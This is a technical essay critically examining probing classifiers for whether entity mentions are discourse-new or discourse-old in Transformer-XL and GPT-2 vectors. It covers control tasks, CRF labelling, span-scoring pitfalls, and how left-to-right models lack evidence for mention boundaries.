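The second and third rows distinguish a probe that uses repetition from one that uses identity. A probe that uses related meanings should label the first three rows "old", and it might lean towards "old" for the cat too, since cats and dogs are similar. A probe that uses familiarity should treat all the rows alike, because all the nouns are common words. Testing for familiarity requires names, such as those of a famous scientist and an invented one, each at first mention.

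The last two columns are identical, which is a problem. A probe that reads nothing but "the", "a" and "another" would pass the test as well as one whose input reflects which dog is which. The way around this is to keep the continuation fixed and change the opening sentence. Let *T* be the total that the probe computes before applying the sigmoid, so that a higher total means "new", and compare

Δ = *T*(after "A dog stopped at the gate") − *T*(after "A truck stopped at the gate").

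A negative Δ means that mentioning a dog in the opening sentence pushes the probe's answer towards "old". The article is the same in both versions, so a probe that relies on it alone gives a Δ of about zero for every continuation. If the probe uses repetition, Δ should be negative for both phrases with "dog" and about zero for "the animal" and "a cat". If it uses identity, Δ should be negative only for "the dog" and "the animal". If it uses related meaning, Δ should be negative for both phrases with "dog" and for "the animal", and perhaps slightly negative for "a cat".

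"Another dog" makes no sense after a mention of a truck, so "Across the road, a dog" would be a better continuation for that row. The test would also need many nouns and sentence frames, since results from a few sentences about dogs could reflect quirks of that one word. Zhu and Frank used sentences about two dogs to test how models behave, but nobody seems to have run this comparison on the hidden states with a probe for discourse status.

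### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

All of these accounts assume the information is in the vectors. But a probe also learns from its training labels, so a powerful one might succeed by memorising which words tend to be new. Loáiciga and colleagues mention the standard work on this problem but did not run the test from that work.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on meaningless labels. In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. For discourse status, "gene" might always count as new and "plant" always as old. A probe can only learn this by memorising words, so its accuracy shows how much it is able to memorise. Then

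selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tried this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. On labelling parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. On a different task, finding which word each word depends on, a bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 points.

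Given these figures, the smaller of the two classification probes, which is linear, provides better evidence. The larger one, with its bilinear attention, could memorise far more, but the two score the same on heads. Memorisation can't easily explain the gap between fastText and Transformer-XL, because a probe can memorise words from fastText vectors too.

Researchers still use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had questioned whether control accuracy reflects only the probe. A method that had seemed highly selective in other tests scored 74% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective. Vectors that preserve the identity of each word make the control task easier for any probe.

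A control task with random labels for words would also fail to expose a probe that relies on repetition, because repetition is real information in the vectors. To expose such a probe, the control has to keep the suspected cue and scramble everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so the control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

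The same method would work for discourse status. Position is a possible cue here too, because the first mention in a document is always new and later ones are increasingly likely to be old. Researchers could train a control probe on new and old labels shuffled among mentions at similar positions, shuffling separately for mentions whose head words had occurred before and those whose head words had not. If the real probe did no better than this control, position and repetition would be enough to explain its score.

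### Random networks can pass a linear probe

Another common check is to probe an untrained language model with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) showed why this check matters, using a simulation that passed two numbers through a random transformation and an untrained network. Once the network's output had about 100 dimensions, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, as well as it could from a trained network.

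An untrained Transformer-XL, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions, would probably do much worse on discourse status than the simulation suggests, because finding an earlier mention in a long text is harder than recovering two numbers. Loáiciga and colleagues did not test one, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on what the model learned. They trained word vectors from scratch for the labelling probe, but this tests what a probe can learn from the labels and does not involve an untrained language model.

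Kutluozen and colleagues suggest further tests, which they applied to vision models. One measures how much of the variation in the vectors the property accounts for. Discourse status would score low on this test even if the model represented it, because one yes-or-no fact can't account for much of a vector that is also used to predict the next word. Their transfer test is more useful. It checks whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. For example, a probe trained on newspaper articles could be tested on the dog sentences without retraining.

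### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a probe that passed all these tests would only show that the information is available. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small Llama and Qwen models how many times a word appears in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answered "8" for a list of ten, although a linear probe could read the correct number from every layer after the embedding layer. Venkatesh traced the error to a late part of the network that overwrites the answer.

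This is a good example of information that a model encodes but doesn't use, though the probe may have been detecting the length of the list instead of the count. The probe's lists contained only the repeated word, so the count always equaled the length. The probe also recovered the length of lists in which every word was different.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and watch what happens, an approach that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced. For the smaller classification probe, the simplest version would take the probe's weights *w*, scale them to a vector *u* of length 1, and subtract that direction from each hidden state:

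*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*.

Then *w* · *h*′ = 0, so the probe classifies every single-word head the same way. If a newly trained probe still finds the distinction in another direction, the removal has to be repeated until no linear probe can find it. If the model then wrote "a dog" more often where "the dog" was correct, and removing random directions had no such effect, this would show that the model had been using the information.

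Loáiciga and colleagues ran no intervention of this kind, and their choice of the last layer would make one difficult to interpret. A last-layer vector affects only the prediction of the next word, because no later attention step uses it, so removing discourse status there couldn't affect how the model treats the entity two sentences later. An intervention would have to remove it in an earlier layer, where later tokens can still retrieve it, and nobody has yet shown that the probe works as well there.

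## How the labelling probe works and where it loses its score

The labelling probe receives the hidden states for a sentence, without human annotations of where the mentions are. It must decide which words belong to a mention, where each mention starts and ends, and whether it is new or old. Its average F1 ranges from 0.78 down to 0.51, depending on the probe's design and whether it marks heads or whole spans. Errors in finding the mentions account for nearly all of the gap between these scores and those of the classification probe.

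### One of five labels for every token

Loáiciga and colleagues borrowed the format from named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The probe gives each token one of five labels:

- B-new for the first token of a discourse-new mention (B stands for "beginning");
- I-new for any later token of that mention (I stands for "inside");
- B-old and I-old for the same positions in a discourse-old mention;
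- O, for "outside", if the token belongs to no mention.

In the plant gene passage, the correct labels for part of the first sentence look like this:

| Token | Version with spans | Version with heads |
|---|---|---|
| isolated | O | O |
| a | B-new | O |
| plant | I-new | O |
| gene | I-new | B-new |
| that | I-new | O |
| prevents | I-new | O |
| the | I-new | O |
| production | I-new | B-new |
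| of | I-new | O |
| pollen | I-new | B-new |

A token can have only one label, so the span version keeps only the outermost mentions. "Pollen" cannot be labelled both as the last word of the gene's span and as a mention of its own. The three mentions have different head words, so the head version can keep all of them.

No label marks the end of a mention, so a mention ends when the probe labels the next token O or B. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, tried a richer scheme with a special label for the last token and found no significant improvement. The missing end label is probably not a big problem here either, though their result is for names, which are usually much shorter than mentions like "a plant gene that prevents the production of pollen".

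Transformer-XL processed each document as a whole, but Loáiciga and colleagues then split the resulting vectors into sentences and gave the probe one sentence at a time. They describe this as a "safety switch" that limits the probe's power. When the probe labels "The gene", it has no access to the sentence that introduced the gene, so any information it uses about earlier sentences must already be in the current sentence's vectors.

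### How the probe scores a sequence of labels

The simpler version of the probe starts with a linear layer, which turns each token's vector into five scores, one for each label:

*l*ᵢ = *W* *h*ᵢ + *b*.

Here *W* is a table of 5 × 1,024 weights and *b* is a list of five constants, so this layer has 5,125 adjustable numbers.

The larger version puts an LSTM (a "long short-term memory" network) in front of the linear layer. An LSTM reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a running summary, in this case a list of 256 numbers:

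*r*ᵢ = LSTM(*h*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ₋₁)

*o*ᵢ = max(0, *r*ᵢ)

*l*ᵢ = *W* *o*ᵢ + *b*.

The second step replaces negative numbers with zero. Each summary depends on the one before it, so the scores for "pollen" can reflect that a mention began eight words earlier. An LSTM of this size has about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, so it can do a lot of computation itself. The equations define it as reading only from left to right, so the scores for "a" do not depend on "plant" or any later word.

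Both versions end with a conditional random field (CRF), which chooses the labels for the whole sentence together. A CRF learns a table *A* of transition scores, one for each pair of neighbouring labels. Lample and colleagues give the standard formula. Leaving aside the scores for the start and end of a sentence, a sequence of labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ has the total score

*s*(*y*) = Σᵢ *l*ᵢ[*y*ᵢ] + Σᵢ *A*[*y*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ₊₁],

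where *l*ᵢ[*y*ᵢ] is the score of label *y*ᵢ for token *i*. The probability of the sequence is

*p*(*y*) = exp(*s*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*y*′)),

where the sum at the bottom runs over every possible sequence *y*′. Training raises the probability of the correct sequence. Afterwards the probe outputs whichever sequence has the highest total.

Suppose the linear layer scores the two tokens in "a plant" separately, giving "a" 2 for O and 1 for B-new, and "plant" 2 for I-new and 1 for O, with all other labels too low to matter. If the probe chose the best label for each token separately, it would choose O and then I-new. That sequence is illegal because it puts "plant" inside a mention that never began. A trained CRF would give the step from O to I-new a low transition score, say −4, and the step from B-new to I-new a positive one, say 1. With the other transitions at 0, the four possible sequences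 score as follows.

| Labels for "a plant" | Token scores | Transition score | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, I-new | 2 + 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B-new, I-new | 1 + 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.66 |
| O, O | 2 + 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 |
| B-new, O | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.09 |

The correct sequence scores highest even though O was the best label for "a" on its own. The evidence from "plant" changed the label of the word before it, which the LSTM could not have done.

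*Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers* (2020) notes that a CRF makes illegal label sequences rare but not impossible, and that it usually improves F1 in named entity recognition by 2 to 3 percent. The paper reports comparable F1 in half the training time from just forbidding illegal transitions. So a CRF may help mainly by keeping labels in a legal order, and it probably can't make up for vectors that contain little evidence of where a mention ends.

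Each training run took 7 to 20 minutes and made only one or two passes through the data. Of the probe's two main parts, Loáiciga and colleagues expected the CRF to learn the rules for ordering labels, such as that I follows B, and the LSTM to learn to distinguish new entities from those already mentioned. Their results suggest that the LSTM mainly contributed something else.

### Finding only the head of a span counts as two errors

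Loáiciga and colleagues computed F1 with *seqeval* (Nakayama, 2018), a standard software package that counts a mention as correct only if its first word, last word and label all match the annotation. In an example from its documentation, a predicted entity that starts one token too early but is otherwise right scores 0.

In the phrase "an environmental cleanup of a defunct smelter", the annotated mention was "an environmental cleanup", but the labelling probe marked only "cleanup" as a new mention. It found the head word and got the status right, but exact matching counts the annotated span as missed and the predicted span as a false alarm. The same output would have been correct in the version that uses only head words.

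The annotated boundary is also debatable. The cleanup's span stops before "of a defunct smelter", although those words identify which cleanup is meant. The gene's span, by contrast, includes everything up to "pollen".

A near miss can cost more than ignoring the mention altogether. Ortmann (2022), in *Fine-Grained Error Analysis and Fair Evaluation of Labeled Spans*, writes F1 in a form that makes this easy to see:

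F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + errors),

where TP is the number of correct predictions and "errors" is the number of misses plus the number of false alarms. Suppose a passage has ten mentions and the probe gets nine right. If it labels nothing for the tenth, it makes one error, and F1 is 18/19, or about 0.95. If it labels only "cleanup", it makes two errors, and F1 falls to 18/20, or 0.90.

Manning (2006) described this problem in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, counting the errors of a system that found names in news text. The system missed 118 names completely and marked 120 where there were none, but in another 649 cases it marked text that overlapped a real name and got the boundary, the type or both wrong. Manning argued that a system trained to maximise F1 would learn to leave uncertain cases unmarked. The labelling probe's training encourages this less, because it maximises the probability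 of the correct labels, not F1.

Ortmann counts each near miss as one error instead of two, which raised the F1 of a German name-finding system from 0.85 to 0.89. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detecting false statements in generated text, uses an alternative score that does not penalise a detector for marking only part of the annotated region, so it would accept "cleanup".

Long mentions are especially hard to match exactly. To get the gene's span right, the probe must label nine tokens correctly and not extend the mention to the tenth. If these ten decisions were independent and each had a 95% chance of being right, the whole span would be right only about 60% of the time. A one-word head needs two such decisions, which would both be right about 90% of the time. The decisions aren't really independent, since the CRF makes them together, but the same per-token accuracy can still produce very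 different scores on heads and spans.

### What the labelling probe scored

Loáiciga and colleagues trained the probe on Transformer-XL's vectors, on fastText's fixed word vectors, and on vectors that started out random and that training adjusted along with the rest of the probe. In the last case, all the information came from the labelled sentences. They also trained a CRF that used only surface features, such as whether a word starts with a capital letter and its last two or three characters.

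The table gives the average F1 over new and old mentions, which appears to weight each class by its size.

| Input to the probe | Heads, with LSTM | Heads, without | Spans, with LSTM | Spans, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| fastText | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| From scratch, 1,024 numbers per word | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| From scratch, 300 numbers per word | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
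| Surface features only | – | 0.59 | – | 0.38 |

Transformer-XL's vectors give the best result in every column. Without the LSTM, they beat vectors of the same size trained from scratch by 0.17 on heads and 0.16 on spans, while fastText's vectors barely improve on trained-from-scratch vectors of their own size and do slightly worse than the surface features. Vector size hardly matters when the probe learns the vectors from scratch, so Transformer-XL's advantage over fastText is unlikely to come only from its larger vectors.

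The LSTM improves every score. It raises fastText's score on spans from 0.33 to 0.57, and because a fastText vector contains nothing about the surrounding words, the LSTM must have combined the words of the sentence itself. Some of Transformer-XL's rise from 0.51 to 0.66 could have the same cause. The score without the LSTM is therefore a better measure of what a simple probe can read from the vectors, since the score with it includes information that becomes available only after further processing of the sentence.

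Splitting the scores by status shows which mentions cause the trouble. These are the results for Transformer-XL:

| Probe | New heads | Old heads | New spans | Old spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With LSTM | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Without LSTM | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

New and old mentions are about equally hard to label when the probe only has to mark heads. With the LSTM, moving from heads to spans lowers the score by only 0.04 on old mentions, but by 0.18 on new ones. The difficulty is probably in finding boundaries, because writers tend to describe an entity at length when they introduce it and use a pronoun or a short phrase afterwards. For a pronoun such as "it", the head and the span are the same. Loáiciga and colleagues don't report scores by mention length, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

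GPT-2 gives nearly the same results as Transformer-XL. On the smaller dataset of shorter documents, GPT-2's average F1 with the LSTM was 0.77 on heads and 0.62 on spans, against 0.76 and 0.63 for Transformer-XL. Without the LSTM, GPT-2 scored 0.69 and 0.51, and Transformer-XL 0.71 and 0.53. All of these figures come from 2019 models, so they don't show how well current models would do.

### Comparing like with like

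Comparing 0.89 with 0.51 overstates how much the score drops when a probe also has to find the mentions. The 0.89 covers only new mentions, which the classification probe handles better than old ones, and the 0.51 comes from the weakest version of the labelling probe on the harder version of the data.

A fair comparison of the two also requires averaging the classification scores over both classes. Weighted by class size, the averages are 0.87 for heads, 0.87 for spans with the preceding context, and 0.85 for spans without it.

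Adding the LSTM raises the score from 0.51 to 0.66. Predicting heads instead of spans then raises it to 0.78, and supplying the mentions raises it to 0.87. So when both probes are at their best, having to find the mentions lowers the score by 0.09 on heads and 0.21 on spans. Both losses are much smaller than the 0.38 gap between the two headline figures.

With the simplest version of each probe, the score drops by 0.16 on heads and 0.34 on spans. The result therefore depends a lot on how much computation the probe is allowed to do, especially when it has to find exact spans.

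### Separating finding from classifying

The labelling probe can fail on a mention by missing it or by giving it the wrong status. An experiment in the appendix to *New or Old?* lets us estimate how much each error contributes. Loáiciga and colleagues trained the same probe to find mentions without classifying them as new or old, which reduces the labels from five to three.

With Transformer-XL and the LSTM, the probe had an F1 of 0.89 for finding heads and 0.76 for finding spans. It found 91% of the heads, and 86% of its head predictions were right. Without the LSTM, F1 fell to 0.81 for heads and 0.60 for spans.

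Dividing the score for the full task by the score for finding alone gives an estimate of how well the probe classifies the mentions that it finds. To see why, let *G* be the number of annotated mentions and *M* the number that the probe predicts. Let *K* be the number of predictions in exactly the right place, and *R* the number that also have the right status. In Ortmann's form of F1, the bottom line is just *G* + *M*, so

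F1 for finding = 2*K* / (*G* + *M*)

F1 for the full task = 2*R* / (*G* + *M*).

Dividing the second by the first gives *R*/*K*, the share of correctly located mentions that the probe also classified correctly. This share is directly comparable to the classification probe's accuracy.

| Transformer-XL | Finding only | Full task | Full task ÷ finding | Accuracy when given the mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
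| Heads, with LSTM | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Heads, without LSTM | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Spans, with LSTM | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.85 to 0.87 |
| Spans, without LSTM | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.87 |

The last two columns are almost the same, so the labelling probe seems to classify the mentions it finds about as well as a probe given annotated mentions. Nearly all of the difference between the two probes therefore comes from finding the mentions.

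Loáiciga and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it is rough. The formula assumes a single set of predictions, but the two scores come from separately trained probes, and a probe that only has to find mentions may find them slightly better. The finding scores also come from single runs, while the full-task scores are averages of five. The standard deviation between runs of the full task was as high as 0.06, so the finding scores could easily be off by a few points. If the true finding score for spans with the LSTM were 0.73 or 0.79 instead of 0.76, the ratio would be 0.90 or 0.84. In either case, localisation would still account for most of the loss.

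The labelling probe also makes mistakes about status, as the classification probe does. For heads with the LSTM, errors in finding mentions account for 0.11 of the shortfall from a perfect score, and wrong status accounts for another 0.11. For spans, errors in finding mentions account for 0.24 and wrong status for 0.10. The loss from wrong status is about the same in both cases, but the loss from errors in finding mentions is more than twice as large when the probe must identify exact boundaries.

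The calculation also bears on the division of labour that Loáiciga and colleagues expected. If the LSTM had mainly learned to tell new from old, it should have helped more with the full task than with finding mentions alone. It helped both about equally, adding 0.07 to the full task and 0.08 to finding on heads, and 0.15 and 0.16 on spans. This suggests that the LSTM helped the probe find mentions, and that whether a mention was new or old was already easy to read from Transformer-XL's vectors.

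### Finding heads hardly requires a language model

With the LSTM, fastText vectors give an F1 of 0.87 for finding heads, only 0.02 below Transformer-XL. Loáiciga and colleagues suggest that finding heads is much like finding nouns, which a probe can mostly do from the words themselves. A fixed vector for "gene" or "pollen" is enough to tell that the word is probably a noun, and the LSTM can use the rest of the sentence for ambiguous words.

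The high score on heads is weak evidence that Transformer-XL represents entities as such. A probe that labelled every noun and pronoun would get most heads right in ordinary prose, even though some nouns don't refer to anything.

The results differ for spans, where Transformer-XL's vectors score 0.76 with the LSTM and fastText's score 0.69. Without the LSTM, the gap widens to 0.60 against 0.39. A linear layer and a CRF can therefore extract quite a lot of information about boundaries from Transformer-XL's vectors that fastText's do not contain. Loáiciga and colleagues conclude that identifying entities from scratch is "hard for this pre-trained model", but their results show a partial ability, and the difficulty lies mainly in identifying exact spans.

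Dividing the scores gives a less consistent estimate of classification accuracy for fastText. With the LSTM, the ratios are 0.80 for heads and 0.83 for spans, close to the classification probe's accuracies of 0.76 and 0.82 with fastText and context. Without the LSTM, the ratio for spans is 0.85, well above the 0.78 that the classification probe reached from the mention alone. The labelling probe without the LSTM finds only 35% of the spans, and those may be mostly pronouns and other short phrases whose status is easy to guess. The same could be true to a lesser degree of Transformer-XL, in which case the ratios would slightly overstate how well the probe would classify the mentions it missed.

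### Which errors the probe made

Loáiciga and colleagues also sorted errors made by the version with the LSTM into types.

| Error | Heads | Spans |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a mention where annotators marked none | 1,252 | 1,254 |
| Predicted nothing where annotators marked a mention | 138 | 63 |
| Labelled a new mention old | 128 | 78 |
| Labelled an old mention new | 263 | 130 |
| Other, mostly wrong boundaries | 138 | 456 |

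Just over 60% of the errors in each column are mentions that the probe labelled but the annotators did not. Mistakes about whether an entity is new or already mentioned make up about a fifth of the errors on heads and a tenth of those on spans. Boundary errors are more than three times as common on spans as on heads.

The table can't be a full list of the probe's errors, however. A recall of 0.59 on new spans and 0.72 on old ones means the probe failed to label about 1,680 annotated spans correctly, but the last four rows account for only 727. The heading describes the errors as "with respect to the POS baseline", a simple rule based on parts of speech, so the table may include only cases where the probe and this rule disagreed, but the paper doesn't explain the phrase. The heads column also adds up to 1,919, not the printed total of 2,054.

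The table's count of false alarms, where the probe marked a head that wasn't there, seems about right. In the experiment that tested only finding heads, the probe's precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.91 imply about 1,300 false alarms, close to the table's 1,252. But they also imply nearly 800 missed heads, and the table lists only 138, so it probably understates how often the probe missed one.

These false alarms may often occur because the probe finds a noun phrase but fails to recognise that it introduces no entity. A probe that labels the "it" in "it is raining", for example, has marked a real pronoun that refers to nothing. Loáiciga and colleagues found that most errors involved "it", "this", "that" and "which". These words can refer to something in some sentences but not in others, and systems that link mentions of the same entity have long had trouble with them.

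More generous scoring would raise the F1 for spans, but not to the 0.89 that heads reach under strict scoring. In the experiment on finding alone, precision and recall for spans were both 0.76, which implies about 1,130 missed spans and as many false alarms. If 456 of the missed spans were near misses, each paired with a false alarm, and each pair counted as one error instead of two, F1 would rise to about 0.80. If every missed span were paired this way, F1 would reach 0.86.

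### Does a simple rule beat the probe?

Loáiciga and colleagues report that a baseline based on parts of speech, the pronoun and article rule from the classification experiment, does better on spans than any of their labelling probes. Its average F1 is 0.67, against 0.66 for the best probe. If such a crude rule could find and classify spans as well as a probe with access to Transformer-XL's vectors, those vectors would seem to add very little.

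But the baselines probably did not have to find the mentions. This is clearest for the baseline that labels everything new, which has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.60 on new spans. Under exact matching, a recall of 1.00 means that it placed the first and last word of all 2,812 new spans correctly, which it could not do just by always giving the same label. Its precision is also exactly the share of annotated spans that are new. It must therefore have received the positions of the gold mentions.

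The evidence that the rule based on parts of speech was given the mention boundaries is strong but indirect. Loáiciga and colleagues define it as a rule about which "entity mentions" count as old, and describe no method for finding them. The scores also suggest that it was given the boundaries. Its precision and recall imply that it predicted about 4,380 spans, of which about 70% were right in both position and status. In the classification experiment, where the rule was given every mention, it got the status right 71% of the time. So nearly all of its 4,380 spans must have had exactly the right boundaries, which is unlikely for a simple rule that had to find them itself, since the best probe managed only 76%.

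If the rule had received every gold span, it should have made 4,695 predictions, but the scores imply about 300 fewer. Its results should also have matched those from the classification experiment, but it found 61% of new spans and 71% of old ones in the labelling experiment, compared with 80% and 57% in the classification experiment. The two experiments may have applied the rule in slightly different ways, and the paper does not say whether the labelling version used gold positions.

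If the rule was given the mentions, it should be compared with the classification probe, which also receives them. That probe's span accuracy is 0.85 to 0.87, far above the rule's 0.71. If the rule instead had to use the spans found by the best probe, which have an F1 of 0.76, it would score only about 0.67 × 0.76, or 0.51. The claim that the baseline beats the probes is therefore not good evidence that Transformer-XL's vectors lack information about entities.

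## Why a left-to-right model has evidence of novelty before it has evidence of boundaries

The labelling probe loses most of its score on exact spans, possibly because a causal language model processes text from left to right. Whether an entity is new depends on earlier text, which the model has already processed when it reaches the mention. But where the mention ends often depends on later words, and the model computes each token's vector without them. The vectors would then contain good evidence of novelty but weaker evidence of boundaries, which would produce the pattern that Loáiciga and colleagues found.

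They did not test this explanation, so it is still a hypothesis. Experiments on newer models support part of it but also suggest it can't account for the whole loss.

### The plant gene, one token at a time

The article has just said that the researchers "have isolated", and the next words are "a plant gene that prevents the production of pollen".

| Token | What its vector can contain | What its vector cannot contain |
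|---|---|---|
| a | An indefinite phrase has started, so the entity is probably new | Which noun will follow |
| plant | Whether the article has mentioned a plant | Whether "plant" is the head or only describes the next noun |
| gene | Whether the article has mentioned this gene | Whether the mention ends here |
| that | The mention probably continues with a relative clause | How long the clause will be |
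| pollen | Every word of the mention | Whether more words will follow |

By "gene", the vector can contain everything needed to classify the entity as new, but no probe could tell from it whether the mention continues. If the sentence had ended after "have isolated a plant gene", the text up to "gene" would have been the same, and so would the vector.

The vector can still contain a forecast. Transformer-XL learned to predict the next word, so its vector for "gene" may reflect the probability

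P(the mention continues | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ).

But even with a perfect forecast, if mentions like this one continued 30% of the time, a probe that always chose the likelier outcome would be wrong in 30% of cases. Forecasts can be much better when the structure is more regular. *ToMMeR* cites Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who found that causal models trained on formal grammars encode boundaries in a form that a linear probe can read.

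This also makes heads harder to find, though probably to a lesser degree. The word "plant" is the head of "a plant" but not of "a plant gene", and in both cases the model computes its vector without access to the next word.

Evidence of novelty can also come after the first word of a mention. "The gene" is old and "the production of pollen" is new, but both start with "the", and the vector for "the" cannot contain information about the noun that follows. The classification probe avoids this problem by adding up the vectors of the whole mention, but the labelling probe has to give "the" a label that includes the entity's status.

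### What the LSTM and the CRF can repair

The labelling scheme has no end label, so "gene" gets I-new whether or not the mention continues. This removes some of the difficulty, because the probe only has to detect the end of the mention at the next token, whose vector reflects the token itself. This is easy when the next token is a full stop, and usually easy when it is the word "that".

The LSTM can't use later words, although it can help the probe continue labelling through "the production of pollen" once a mention has begun. The CRF can use later evidence. If the vector for "gene" in "The gene" is strong evidence for I-old, the CRF will score B-old above B-new for "The", since I-old rarely follows B-new.

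But this only works if the later word's label depends on the answer. In the invented sentence "Researchers isolated a plant gene with two functions", the functions belong to the gene, so they are part of its mention. If the sentence ended "with two colleagues" instead, the colleagues would be a separate mention.

| Sentence ends in | with | two | last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| functions | I-new | I-new | I-new |
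| colleagues | O | B-new | I-new |

The last word determines which labelling of "with two" is correct, but its own correct label is I-new in both sentences, so its score adds the same amount to both labellings. The vectors for "with" and "two" are also identical across the sentences, because the text up to that point is identical. If the probe is choosing only between these two labellings, it must therefore choose the same one both times and get one sentence wrong. Neither the LSTM nor the CRF can fix this.

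This would help explain why the probe classifies mentions well once it has found them. Every label inside a mention includes "new" or "old", so the CRF can use evidence from later words to decide the status of earlier ones. It can't always do this for boundaries.

Two of Loáiciga and colleagues' results suggest that missing later words are only part of the problem. Adding the LSTM made the probe much better at finding spans without giving it access to any more later words, so much of the simpler probe's shortfall must have come from a linear layer's inability to extract evidence that was already available. In the "environmental cleanup" error, the probe missed the beginning of the mention, although the vector for "an" should already have contained evidence that an indefinite phrase was starting.

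### Waiting for one more word

Popovič and Färber (2024) provide the most direct evidence from frozen causal models. In *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, they trained small classifiers to find names. In their example, "New York Film Festival", a classifier can't always determine after "New York" whether the name is complete.

They trained a classifier to judge, from the model's attention weights, whether a name starts at one token and ends at another. One version used the attention from the name's last token back to its first. Another used the attention from the token after the name. Waiting for that extra token improved F1 for all seven models on both datasets, by 1.4 to 4.2 points. For GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, F1 rose from 91.1 to 94.2 on the news dataset CoNLL-2003 and from 81.5 to 83.9 on OntoNotes, which has more types of name.

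The gain supports the hypothesis, but most of the shortfall remained. One extra word may also be too little for long mentions like the plant gene's.

### Removing the causal mask

Another approach is to let the model use later words when it computes each vector. A causal model excludes them with a causal mask, a table of numbers that it adds to the attention scores. If *s*ⱼᵢ is the score that token *j* gives token *i*, the attention weight is

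αⱼᵢ = exp(*s*ⱼᵢ + *m*ⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ⱼₖ + *m*ⱼₖ),

where *m*ⱼᵢ is 0 if *i* is at or before *j*, and −∞ if it comes later. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later tokens get no weight. Setting every *m*ⱼᵢ to 0 removes the mask.

Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, did this with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They divided each model's 32 layers into four groups of eight and removed the mask from every combination of groups, which gave 16 versions of each model. They fine-tuned each version to label tokens, with a simple classifier on top and no CRF. They scored the results with *seqeval*, as Loáiciga and colleagues did.

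The table gives F1 on the test data with the mask in every layer and with the best combination of masked and unmasked layers.

| Task | Llama2-7B, masked | Llama2-7B, best | Mistral-7B, masked | Mistral-7B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.756 | 0.927 |
| Things praised or criticised in restaurant reviews | 0.482 | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.659 |
| Words that report events | 0.574 | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.639 |
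| Short phrases (chunking) | 0.864 | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.892 |

The large gain on names is weaker support for the hypothesis than its size suggests, because the classifier also had to label each name's type, such as place or organisation. At "New", it would have to choose a type before the vector could show whether the name was "New York" or something longer. Without a CRF, later tokens could not correct that choice. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from more accurate type labels, and the scores don't show how much comes from more accurate boundaries.

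Chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases such as "a plant gene" and "the production", is closer to a pure test of boundaries. Removing the mask improved chunking by only 0.02. However, these phrases usually stop at the head noun, so chunking doesn't test the long endings that a causal model should find hardest.

Dukić and Šnajder also measured the share of grammatical links from the labelled words that point to the right. It was highest for names, at 59%, which fits their large gain. But it was second highest for chunking, at 52%, where the gain was smallest. So this share doesn't reliably predict how much later words will help.

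Access to later words is also not enough. Dukić and Šnajder trained a causal model with 68 million parameters from scratch, and removing the causal mask during fine-tuning did not improve its performance. Removing the mask from every layer of Llama2-7B lowered the score on restaurant reviews from 0.482 to 0.402.

BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, came closer to the design of a probe. They removed the mask and briefly trained each model on Wikipedia to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, without labels for phrases or names. They then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its vectors. Chunking improved by 4% to 5% in the three models for which they discuss the gain. Removing the mask without the extra training made most models much worse, so removing it alone can't serve as a quick test on Transformer-XL. Reading in both directions also doesn't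 guarantee a better result, since the unmodified causal models had already beaten a smaller bidirectional one.

### Repeating the input

A model can also use later words, without any change to its attention mask, if the input contains the text twice. In the second copy, "gene" comes after the whole first copy, including "that prevents the production of pollen".

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) showed in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* that this works in Mistral-7B without fine-tuning. They compared sentences that had the same first half but different second halves. In a single copy, the vectors for the first half are identical, because the model computes them before it reaches any difference. In the second copy, they were typically more similar when the second halves had similar meanings, so they must have contained information about later words.

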